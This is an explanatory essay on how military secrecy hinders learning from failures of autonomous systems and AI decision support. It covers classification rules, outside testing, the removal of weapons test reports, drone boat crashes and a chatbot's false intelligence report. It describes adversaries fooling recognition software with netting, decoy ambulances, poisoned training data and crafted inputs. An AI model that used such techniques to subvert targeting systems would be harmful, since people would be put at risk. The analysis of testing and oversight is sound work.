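# Military secrecy and learning from the failures of autonomous systems

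## What armed forces keep secret, and how organisations learn from failures

Military secrecy restricts what people may know about an armed force's plans, weapons and weaknesses. It protects soldiers from adversaries who would use that knowledge against them, but it can also keep one part of an armed force from learning about a fault that another part has found.

Suppose an army unit uses software that picks out possible targets in drone video. After an update, an analyst notices that the software labels a common type of water tanker as a missile launcher. Her report quotes the performance of a secret sensor, so she has to file it inside a programme that only a few hundred people may enter. A marine unit runs the same software with the same update. Nobody in that unit belongs to the programme, and its members may not tell outsiders about the error, so the marines go on trusting the label.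 The example is hypothetical, but the two services do use some of the same software. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the US Army and the Marine Corps hold the Maven Smart System, which is used for intelligence and targeting, under separate agreements.

### Autonomous systems, decision support and incidents

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. AI decision support is software that proposes targets, assessments or plans that people then act on.

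The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers a narrower class of systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Operators of human-supervised weapons can watch an engagement and halt it, while semi-autonomous weapons attack only what an operator has selected. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or anything else that is not a weapon, so it excludes some autonomous systems, such as a surveillance drone that plans its own route.

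Some of these weapons are decades old. In an April 2026 paper, the advocacy group ARI lists the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot, an air-defence missile whose failures are among the best known in the field. Engineers wrote fixed rules for these older systems and can in principle trace an error to its cause. Developers train machine-learning systems on data instead, and cannot reliably predict how these systems will respond to unfamiliar inputs.

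The line between decision support and autonomy is disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Maven is decision support, because people decide what to do with the targets it proposes. CSIS would nonetheless extend the directive's definition to any software that can select targets and direct weapons without an operator, arguing that targeting software will soon do so. It is also uncertain how much the people in the chain really decide. ARI considers it unclear whether analysts in the 2026 war in Iran had the time and ability to assess the software's recommendations.

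Several of the best documented recent failures involve decision-support software, where a person approved the strike. These cases are good evidence about secrecy, because a fault report passes through much the same commands, contractors and classification rules whether or not a person approved the action. They are much weaker evidence about how autonomous systems fail, because outsiders often cannot tell whether the person overlooked the software's error or made the error alone. They also cannot show how far a fault would go if nobody had to approve each action.

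An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or acted outside what people had intended or approved. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not, either because somebody stopped it or by luck. For example, an operator might cancel an attack seconds before a battery fires on a friendly aircraft. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as first issued in 2012 and reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists coding errors, human error and enemy cyber attack among the causes. Until investigators have ruled out enemy action, they have a legitimate reason to keep quiet about what they find.

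### Classification, need to know and compartments

The American secrecy rules are a convenient example because they are public. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets them out, and it still defined the system in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government. An authorised official may mark information Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also fall into one of eight categories. One covers weapons systems and another covers the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, so together they include almost any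 fault in a weapon. The marking normally lasts ten years, though the official can set up to 25, and either period is likely to outlast the version of the software that had the fault.

Anyone who quotes or summarises classified material must copy its classification markings into the new document, so a fault report that reproduces one secret figure becomes secret. Authors can avoid this by moving the figure to a classified annex, and under the order they should do so whenever practicable.

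To see classified information, a person needs a favourable vetting decision, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know, meaning that their task requires that particular information. The need-to-know requirement works badly for fault reports, because Marines who have never heard of a fault will not ask for the report on it. Whoever holds the report therefore has to work out who else runs the software.

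Even so, ordinary classification need not stop the army analyst from warning the marines. The White House order treats the Department of Defense as a single agency for sharing most classified information. Agencies must also make such information as accessible as possible to people who qualify to see it. If there is an imminent threat to life, an agency head can authorise disclosure even to people who don't qualify.

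Compartments are a harder barrier than classification alone, because they restrict classified material further, and even cleared people can see it only once someone has admitted them to that programme. Officials may create these "special access programs" when the threat to the information is exceptional and the normal rules seem too weak, and they must keep the number of people admitted reasonably small. Under the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), umbrella programmes contain compartments, which contain sub-compartments, and each counts as a separate programme. Such programmes can enter the combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations, only through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Anyone who wants to brief a command's staff on a fault inside a programme must first coordinate the staff's admission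 with the Joint Staff's special access office.

The existence of some programmes is secret. FAS (2013) described these "unacknowledged" programmes, along with "waived" ones, about which the Pentagon may inform only eight senior members of Congress. A unit cannot ask about faults in a programme it has never heard of. FAS also recalled the House Armed Services Committee's 1991 conclusion that the special access system was harming the national security it was supposed to support. That criticism followed costly management failures, such as the abandoned A-12 naval aircraft, and bears only indirectly on software faults. By 2013 FAS was hearing such complaints less often, partly because the Pentagon had standardised how it ran the programmes.

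The government also withholds some unclassified information from general release, under the label "controlled unclassified information". Both this and classified information now pass through AI tools, and ISOO (2026) issued guidance on handling them there. Contracts can also contain non-disclosure terms that bar a supplier from passing on what it learns about a system. Contractors in special access programmes face tighter limits. An older Department of Defense directive barred them from giving programme material to members of Congress without approval from the Pentagon's special access office.

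### Reluctance to admit failure

None of these rules permits an officer to hide a failure because it is embarrassing. The White House order forbids classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. However, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a report was classified to protect security or to avoid embarrassment, because a report on a failed weapon will usually both reveal a weakness and embarrass somebody. The order encourages people who hold information to challenge its classification, and gives them a right of appeal and protection from retribution, but only people with lawful access to the document can use this procedure.

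Officials can also withhold information for reasons that have little to do with an enemy. FAS recorded that in 2018 the Pentagon classified previously open information about future flight tests of missile defences and deleted the numbers of troops in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan from a quarterly report. The flight-test information might well have helped an adversary. The case for hiding the troop numbers was weaker, because they were already three months old, and Representative Jackie Speier told Defense Secretary James Mattis that hiding them brought no combat advantage. Mattis replied that Americans should know everything that "doesn't give the enemy an advantage". That is a sensible test, and under it a good deal of withheld information should probably be released.

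The effect of withholding information sometimes matters more than the motive. *Special Operations Forces* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the civilian officials who oversee purchases for special operations forces cannot always get programme information or attend the relevant meetings. Classification could explain this, but so could an ordinary wish to avoid oversight.

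Over-classification falls between following the secrecy rules and abusing them. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported on an October memorandum in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg blamed the department's classification procedures for "trapping vital data in stovepipes". An earlier Air Force notice had described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) likewise treats over-classification as a chronic obstacle to sharing intelligence quickly. These complaints come from inside the government, but they concern information in general, and none includes a count of fault reports that failed to reach the people who needed them.

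### The case for secrecy

Someone who publishes a fault in a weapon also tells adversaries how to defeat it. If they reveal that a recognition program misses vehicles under a certain kind of netting, an adversary can buy the netting. If the program mistakes ambulances for missile launchers, an adversary can park ambulances where the program will identify them as targets, and then broadcast the result. ARI, which wants Congress to put tighter controls on military AI, expects adversaries to exploit such weaknesses through corrupted training data, inputs designed to fool a model, and electronic warfare.

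Slow repairs strengthen the argument for secrecy. A civilian software company can often fix a flaw before describing it, but in war the enemy may read about a fault within hours, while the repair takes weeks or months. Directive 3000.09 adds to the delay because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, a weapon must be tested again after its operating state changes, including through machine learning. This safety rule therefore lengthens the period in which the enemy could use a known fault. Commanders could withdraw the weapon in the meantime, but switching off an air-defence battery removes the protection it provides. Disclosure also helps an adversary that has already found the fault, because learning that the other side knows gives it a reason to strike before the repair.

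According to the mosaic argument, documents that are harmless separately can cause the same damage in combination. A schedule of software updates and a list of dates on which a unit stopped flying each reveal little, but together they may show which version failed. The executive order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals something that the separate items do not. Josh Wallin, a defence researcher whom Lawrence interviewed, raised this as a risk of faster declassification. He also worried that an adversary might obtain American information through allies with weaker cybersecurity. This second concern is a reason to limit sharing as well as publication, because a fault report can leak from any additional recipient, however trustworthy.

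Still, the argument is a much stronger reason for keeping a fault out of the newspapers than for keeping it from other units with the same software. An enemy who learns to fool the software in one unit can fool it in every unit that uses it, and only those who know about the fault can take precautions. A warning can also omit the details. An instruction to stop relying on the vehicle labels in a particular version gives operators most of what they need and an enemy little.

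### The five steps of learning

For an organisation to learn from a failure, its people have to notice it, report it, investigate it, share the finding and correct every system that has the fault. If an early step fails, the later ones cannot happen.

To notice a failure, somebody has to compare what the system did with what it should have done. Directive 3000.09 helps by requiring training that lets operators understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. But if the software's recommendation and the results of the strike are held in separate compartments, nobody may ever compare them. Machine learning makes the comparison more important, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer without the warning signs that operators of older software learned to recognise. Secrecy also excludes independent testers who might have found the fault before any unit received the system.

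A person who has noticed a fault must then report it to somebody able to act, through a channel cleared for the information. Under the White House order, even a negligent disclosure through the wrong channel can bring a reprimand, loss of access or dismissal, but the order sets no penalty for staying silent. Near misses are especially easy to leave unreported, because there are no casualties or wreckage to explain.

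Investigators need the system's logs, an account of the operation and help from the company that built the software. The company's engineers may lack clearance for the operational data, while military investigators with clearance may have no access to the inner workings of the company's model. Investigators are then tempted to settle for the cause that everyone can see, which may be the operator's decision.

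Need-to-know rules and compartments hinder the sharing of findings more than any other step in learning from failures. Investigators can find the exact cause of a failure and still help only the unit that suffered it, because they cannot send the finding to other users or do not know who those users are. Allies may be even less likely to receive the finding than other units at home. Defense Daily's *Classification Remains Barrier to DoD Space Information Sharing with Allies* reports GAO's finding that over-classification has for years hampered the Pentagon's sharing of space information with partners.

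A supplier can sometimes correct a fault despite these obstacles by sending repaired software to every customer without explaining the reason. The marines in the example would then have their software fixed without learning that it had been faulty. But customers who do not know why an update matters may postpone it, and they will have no reason to recheck the targets they approved with the old version. The supplier also cannot repair copies it does not know about. If a secret programme has modified the software for its own use, its copy may keep the fault long after the others are fixed.

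## Testing by outsiders when the system is secret

Independent testers can find a fault in an armed force's system before it causes an accident, but secrecy leaves very few people able to do so.

### Who may test a military system

Hardly anyone tests a secret system except its builder, the Pentagon and contractors with security clearances. The company that builds the system tests it first, and the military programme office that buys it checks the results against the contract. Each service also has its own test organisation, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which tries the system with ordinary troops in conditions close to combat. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these tests for the whole Pentagon and reports to the Defense Secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons that failed, including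 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam, according to a letter that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) sent to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in August. The main contractor supporting DOT&E is the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, which manages the test data.

Even DOT&E is only partly an outsider. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a research institute, points out in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* that the military personnel who do the testing answer to their own service, whose leaders have reasons to field weapons quickly.

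The office has also shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop every function that was redundant or not required by law, and its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, some of it in fields they did not know. One of those fields was electronic warfare, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number of programmes under oversight also fell, from 265 to 173 according to the Warren letter, or from 251 to 152 according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Both counts show a drop of more than a third, though some of the programmes removed had ended or merged with others.

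Secret programmes suffered because DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, lost some of its secure workspace, and even testers with every necessary clearance need a secure room to read classified files. A halt to the Institute for Defense Analyses contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO has asked whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee classified programmes that are not major acquisitions.

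DOT&E also does not oversee many of the programmes on faster purchasing routes. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" pathway, which skips some of the usual steps. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. DOT&E's staff told GAO that the services might use the pathway to avoid certain tests. An AI program that is both secret and fast-tracked could therefore reach troops without being tested by anyone outside the service that bought it.

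### What an outside red team needs

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave, to find its faults before they do harm. To red-team the software in the earlier example, which mistook water tankers for missile launchers, outsiders would need a copy of it, or at least a way to run it. If it runs only on a classified network, they would need clearances, and if it belongs to a compartment, someone would have to admit them to the programme. The supplier's contract may forbid lending out a copy even when nothing in the software is classified.

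The team would also need realistic data. It could film water tankers with a commercial drone, but the software works on video from a military sensor whose performance is secret, and that footage is classified. Tests on commercial video would provide much weaker evidence, because a machine-learning model may do well on it and badly on military video, or the other way round.

Need-to-know rules keep outside testers from learning the system's mission. The same labelling error might be harmless in a program that counts vehicles for a traffic survey and lethal in one that proposes targets. Testers can guess how commanders use the output and how long an analyst has to check it, but if they guess wrong, they will spend their time on failures that hardly matter.

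Finally, outsiders need freedom to publish. A tester with a clearance gets everything else outsiders need, but must sign a non-disclosure agreement that bars the team from revealing classified findings. Publication matters because it reaches users the testers have never heard of, such as the marines in the example. Officials may object even to work that an author says rests on public sources, as they did to the physicist Theodore Postol's article on the Patriot.

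Testing by cleared people can still work well. *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that an Army official warned in a September 2025 memo that an adversary could gain lasting, undetectable access to NGC2, a prototype command network. The defence company Anduril, one of its suppliers, replied that the memo described an outdated version. The Army's chief information officer said that most of the problems had taken only days or weeks to resolve. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Congress nonetheless limited the project's continued funding by half until the Pentagon could show with "high assurance" that the system was secure. If the Army's account is right, insiders found serious flaws and fixed most of them without help from the public.

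The Pentagon invites outsiders to look for flaws in its less sensitive systems. DC3's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* describes a programme, run by the Pentagon's cyber crime centre, that has taken reports from volunteer security researchers since 2016. In January 2021 the Pentagon extended it from public websites to all of its publicly accessible information systems. The programme still excludes targeting software that runs on a classified network. It also concerns security holes, and a model can mislabel trucks without having one.

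Some material about the Pentagon's methods is also public. As of July 2026, DOT&E's *Publications* page listed a November 2023 workshop on testing AI and autonomy. Such a workshop can teach outsiders how the Pentagon thinks about testing AI, but they need test results to judge whether a particular system works.

### The removal of the weapons test reports

The public relied largely on DOT&E's annual reports for test results. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to all of them, going back to 2000. Its director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. Readers now need a Common Access Card, an identity card that the Pentagon issues to its personnel and some contractors. But many of the files stayed on the same website, where anyone who had their addresses could open them. POGO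 could still do so on 17 August and has posted its own copies.

The Pentagon had tried a milder measure before. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns* (2021) reported that DOT&E would split its 2021 report into a public version and a fuller one marked as controlled unclassified information. The office dropped the restricted version in January 2023 (Breaking Defense, 2023).

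The 2026 removal is hard to defend under federal law. If DOT&E's annual report to Congress is classified or controlled, the director must also submit an unclassified version with no restrictions on distribution. POGO cites a second statute that requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website, and concludes that the removal appears to break the law.

The Pentagon explained itself in statements to journalists. In the fullest quotation, published in Responsible Statecraft, it made the mosaic argument that adversaries could use AI and other tools to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defences and infrastructure.

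AI does make the argument stronger. One year's entry on one weapon may reveal little, but someone who read 26 reports could find out which problems the Pentagon never fixed, and perhaps which weapons share a troublesome component. That work once took a team of analysts weeks, and a language model can now do much of it cheaply. It could also combine the reports with contract notices, budget documents and news stories about accidents.

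The removal does little to prevent this. Any serious adversary has had years to download the old reports, and a careless one would at most be slowed down, since it can still get them from POGO. Restricting future reports would protect more, but the official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not clarify whether the Pentagon intends to do that. As a more precise remedy, DOT&E can put a sensitive finding in the classified version of its report, and it could check for dangerous combinations before it publishes the rest.

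The Pentagon restricted the reports without classifying them. If it had classified them as a compilation, the White House order would have required an official to be able to describe the damage that releasing them would cause. In its public statements, the Pentagon has not identified any particular combination of facts in the reports that would help an enemy.

Engineers with an access card can still read the reports, but those at universities, at new companies without Pentagon contracts or in allied armed forces lose an official record of how earlier weapons failed, unless they know where to find the copies. Congress should still receive its own version, but Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, argued in Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) that without the reports lawmakers have much less information when they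 decide how to buy weapons. A coalition that opposed the earlier restriction argued that the reports were useful to Congress largely because the public could read them too, according to the R Street Institute's *Coalition to Pentagon*. Few members of Congress are weapons engineers, so they benefit when independent experts can read a report and tell them what is wrong with it.

Some of the information outsiders lose has almost no value to an enemy. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024 records that the office judged testing adequate in 18 of 28 evaluations, partly adequate in 4 and inadequate in 6. The inadequate share was 21 percent, up from 10 percent over the previous eight years. A member of Congress could use that figure to ask the Pentagon why inadequate testing had become more common.

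Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that recent editions of the reports had already lost most of their critical force. The reports also cover only programmes on the oversight list, so a fault in a small AI programme might never have appeared in them. Even so, the mosaic argument supports editing future reports carefully, but gives the Pentagon little reason to hide the whole archive.

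### Drone failures that became public in 2025

Several failures of autonomous systems in 2025 became public through leaks and press inquiries. In May the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. More than a dozen rejected their instructions and went idle, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Crews worked until nine the next morning to tow the boats to shore. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of safety violations and of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless somebody fixed the software configuration immediately. They also accused Anduril of misleading the military. The public learned of this six months later, when the Wall Street Journal obtained the report. Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes the Journal's account, including the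 Navy's reply that it had handled the exercise safely.

Two accidents followed that summer. During one test, a drone boat made by BlackSea Technologies suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers got him out, and he declined medical attention. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* quotes an account of what appears to be the same test. According to that account, crews were supposed to keep the autonomy software off until the boats were well out to sea.

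A few weeks later, a drone boat stalled off California. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and published the story in August 2025. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the autonomy software that other companies supplied. The Navy and the two boat makers declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the software. L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety.

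Faults in how two companies' products work together are a good reason to want an outside tester. The boat maker knows its engine controls and the software supplier knows its code, but each may withhold details from the other as trade secrets, so neither can easily test the combination alone. The Navy can bring them together, and presumably did, but the published accounts rely too heavily on one anonymous source to establish what either company learned.

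In November 2025 two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. One fell 8,000 feet nose first and the other spiralled to the ground. Reuters reported the crashes in *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, drawing on an Air Force test summary. Air Force Special Operations Command confirmed that the demonstration took place but would not comment further. An Anduril spokesperson called the crashes "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said that Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours, but did not provide the results of those tests. Reuters could not determine how many flights had failed. Two crashes would be alarming in 20 tests but might be excellent in 500, so outsiders cannot judge the drone without knowing how many tests there were.

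Other armed forces had reason to want that number too. Anduril delivered its first Altius drones to Taiwan in August 2025 and had sent hundreds to Ukraine. Taiwan's army would not discuss how its Anduril drones performed, and Ukraine's armed forces cited laws on state secrets. Anduril may have told both customers about the crashes privately, but public statements by the company and its customers don't show whether it did.

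Anduril answered the coverage in a blog post, which Chomsky quotes at length in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. "We do fail … a lot," the company wrote, and it accused reporters of picking a few bad days out of thousands of tests a year. It acknowledged that a software fault had forced crews to tow several drone boats ashore and said that engineers had fixed it before testing resumed. It also said that engineers in an Altius trial had found and fixed a software fault affecting the launch tube, and that the drone flew two days later.

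This is a reasonable defence. Tests are meant to produce failures, and a company that fears publicity over every crash may test less boldly. If Anduril's account is accurate, its engineers noticed, investigated and corrected these faults without outside help. The sailors' report is evidence that people inside the Navy spoke up too. But Anduril published its list of failures only after reporters asked about them, and outsiders cannot independently check that the repairs worked. None of the accounts shows that classification delayed a repair, and the silence may have had more to do with embarrassment and commercial interest.

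### Commercial models on classified networks

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, present a different problem because outsiders can freely test the commercial version. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements to use such technology on its classified networks. OECD's *Pentagon Signs AI Agreements with Tech Giants for Secret Military Operations* names the companies as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, and says the uses include mission planning and weapons targeting. The Pentagon left out Anthropic after a dispute over ethics.

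Government scientists also test commercial models. The Commerce Department announced on 5 May 2026 that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for security tests before releasing them. Within a week the department removed the details from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The tests may well have gone ahead, but outsiders lost access to the official description of what the companies had agreed to.

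Good results on the commercial version are limited evidence of how well the Pentagon's copy will perform. The military copy may have different instructions, tools and safeguards, and it will work on documents that no outside tester has seen. A model that summarises news articles accurately could still misread an intelligence report full of abbreviations.

The developer also loses access to much of this. On its commercial service, a company can examine requests and answers, subject to its privacy rules, and notice when many users encounter the same error. A classified network is separate from the internet, and a conversation that quotes secret material is itself secret. The company still knows how it trained the model and how the model performed in tests before delivery. For anything else, it depends on what the Pentagon shares and on any cleared employees the Pentagon allows to work inside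 the network.

Those employees may be unable to explain a fault to the uncleared colleagues who are training the next model. Their best option is probably to reproduce the error with harmless inputs. If a model confuses two secret radar sites because their names are similar, an engineer could check whether it also confuses two similarly named railway stations and, if it does, send that example to the whole company. This won't work for faults that appear only with the secret data.

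Limited visibility also weakens the conditions that companies set on the use of their models, because a company that cannot see how officers use its model will struggle to know whether they have broken those conditions. The Federation of American Scientists argues that such "red lines" matter only if enforceable technical and contractual safeguards back them up.

The Pentagon also plans to have companies train versions of their models on classified data. This could make the models much better at military work, since public text contains little about how a secret sensor performs or how analysts write their reports. However, a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data, so the Pentagon would have to protect the trained version as carefully as the data. Outside researchers could then test only the commercial version. Further training can also change how a model behaves on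 tasks unrelated to the new data, so testers with security clearances would need to repeat earlier safety tests on the secret version.

METR could publish that judgement without the examples, so readers learned that they should trust the monitoring less. DOT&E had seen the classified test results, so its unclassified reports gave the public something similar. The comparison has limits, since Anthropic chose to give METR access and no secrecy law prevented it. A cleared reviewer of a military model would need the Pentagon's permission to see the evidence, and could publish an unfavourable conclusion only if officials agreed that it revealed no secrets.

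## Reporting failures from inside the armed forces

Analysts and soldiers who use a military system every day can notice faults that outside testers cannot see. Other units benefit only if these users report the faults to someone who can investigate and share the results. In spring 2026 a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, and the public knows little about what the Pentagon learned from it.

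### A chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, American commanders received a mistaken intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The public heard about it only on 18 September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

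Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises CNN's account of how the mistake arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command took information about the ship's cargo manifest from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

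Commanders believed it. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account, in which two of four sources said that armed troops were preparing to board the ship and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that the analyst had relied on a chatbot, which was wrong about the cargo. They halted the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The second remark is a guess, since China might only have protested, but a mistaken raid on a Chinese ship would still have been serious.

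CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The chatbot used classified intercepts, which suggests that it ran on a classified network, although the analyst may have pasted them in. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's requests for comment.

The accounts also do not explain why officials took a second look. A standing rule may have required them to check the sources before a boarding, in which case a safeguard worked, though very late. But if one officer happened to be suspicious, the armed forces caught the problem by luck and may miss the next one.

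### Whether a reporting system would have helped

A reporting system records failures after somebody has noticed them, so it could not have caught this mistake directly, but a warning about earlier errors might have prevented it. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, The Maritime Executive reports. If people had reported those errors and somebody had circulated a warning, the analyst might have checked the chatbot's answer against the manifest, and officers who received the report might have asked where the claim came from. They had little reason to ask, because the familiar format apparently made the report look like conventional intelligence, as Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The sources' remark is too general to show how similar the earlier errors were, and therefore how much a warning would have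 helped.

Somebody must have reported the error up the chain of command, since the operation stopped. But a commander only needs to hear that the claim about the cargo is false, while the people who maintain the chatbot need the analyst's question, the documents the chatbot drew on and its answer. A good reporting system would require officials to send them all of this. It is not publicly known whether anyone did.

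Investigators would then have to work out what went wrong. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear components, misread a technical term in the manifest, or relied on an intercepted message that was false. The analyst may also have asked a leading question. These causes need different remedies. An engineer might be able to correct a misread term, but changing the software will not help much if the intercept was false. To tell the causes apart, investigators would need the record of the conversation and the intercepts, which the supplier's engineers may not have clearance to see.

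Secrecy is a much weaker obstacle to sharing the main lesson. A chatbot's unchecked answer can reach a commander formatted as a finished intelligence report, so somebody should check the original sources before anyone acts on it. The Pentagon could send this warning to every command without naming the ship, the intercept or the operation. A more technical finding would be more sensitive. If the chatbot confused certain cargo codes, for example, an adversary who learned this could put those codes on a harmless shipment to provoke a raid.

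The fault would also be difficult to correct everywhere. American officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims to give leading models to its three million civilian and military personnel, at every level of classification. Fixing one chatbot would not help people who use the others. The Pentagon could instead require every analyst to mark claims that came from AI and attach the underlying sources, but CNN found no single standard for verifying such claims.

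Someone would also have to withdraw the false report from everyone who received it. If a copy stayed in an intelligence database, another chatbot could later retrieve it and present it as evidence.

### The AI Incident Repository

In November 2023 the Pentagon published a toolkit for people working on its AI projects. Its list of about 70 items included an AI Incident Repository, which according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong* would hold a "collection of AI incidents and failures for review and to improve future development". Personnel could not yet use the repository, which was still in development, and the Pentagon's guidance on how to respond to an incident was also unfinished. The toolkit did link to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of civilian cases such as autonomous vehicles hitting pedestrians.

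It is unclear whether the repository ever opened. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reports that officials told Congress's auditors that a branch of the Pentagon's AI office "plans" to gather and share lessons from across the department. This suggests that some of the sharing had not yet begun nearly three years after the toolkit appeared. However, the officials were describing lessons from the Pentagon's tools and best practices for AI, and may have meant something separate from a record of failures.

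Even a finished repository might not have warned anyone about the chatbot. The Pentagon described it as a resource for improving future development, which would help engineers more than an officer deciding today whether to trust a report. Classification would also limit its use, because an unclassified repository could not hold the full file on the Chinese ship and many developers could not open a Top Secret one. The Pentagon could publish a short unclassified summary to its staff and keep the full file on a classified network, but somebody would need the time and authority to write the summary.

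Secrecy may not be the main reason lessons go uncollected. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* recommended that the Defense Department and three largely civilian agencies (Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration) require officials to gather lessons systematically when they buy AI. HSToday's *Agencies Must Strengthen AI Procurement Practices by Capturing Lessons Learned* explains that officials at all four had told GAO they were not prepared to share such knowledge because their policies did not require anyone to collect it. The lessons concerned matters such as contract terms and testing requirements, which are rarely as sensitive as a failed operation. If the Pentagon did not collect even these, secrecy would not be needed to explain its failure to circulate reports of operational errors.

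### The office responsible for AI

The Pentagon calls its approach to safe and trustworthy AI "Responsible AI". The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office led this work until late 2026. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 efforts, and that the office's own records showed 29 were incomplete in April 2026. By February 2026 the office had filled only three of the ten posts authorised for the work, and it told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that it was unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation.

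The Responsible AI Working Council, where officials from across the department are supposed to discuss common problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The AI office blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have eased. The Air Force, for instance, had struggled to obtain other organisations' practices while setting up its own oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council has since met again, but it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but both recommendations were still open in late October.

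A council like this could have told other commands about a chatbot's errors. But it was meeting again by August 2025, months before the incident with the Chinese ship, so the long gap in its meetings does not directly explain what went wrong. The gap is better evidence that the Pentagon gave sharing experience a low priority. None of the reasons officials gave for the gap involved secrecy.

In summer 2025, GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one use of AI each. Some of the projects were weapons for recognising targets or defeating camouflage, according to a picture caption in Eisner (2026), *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Seven respondents said somebody would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*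 (2026). Four said their offices had not identified any operational risks. GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. Still, if nobody compares a system's outputs with what happened, few of its errors will be found and reported.

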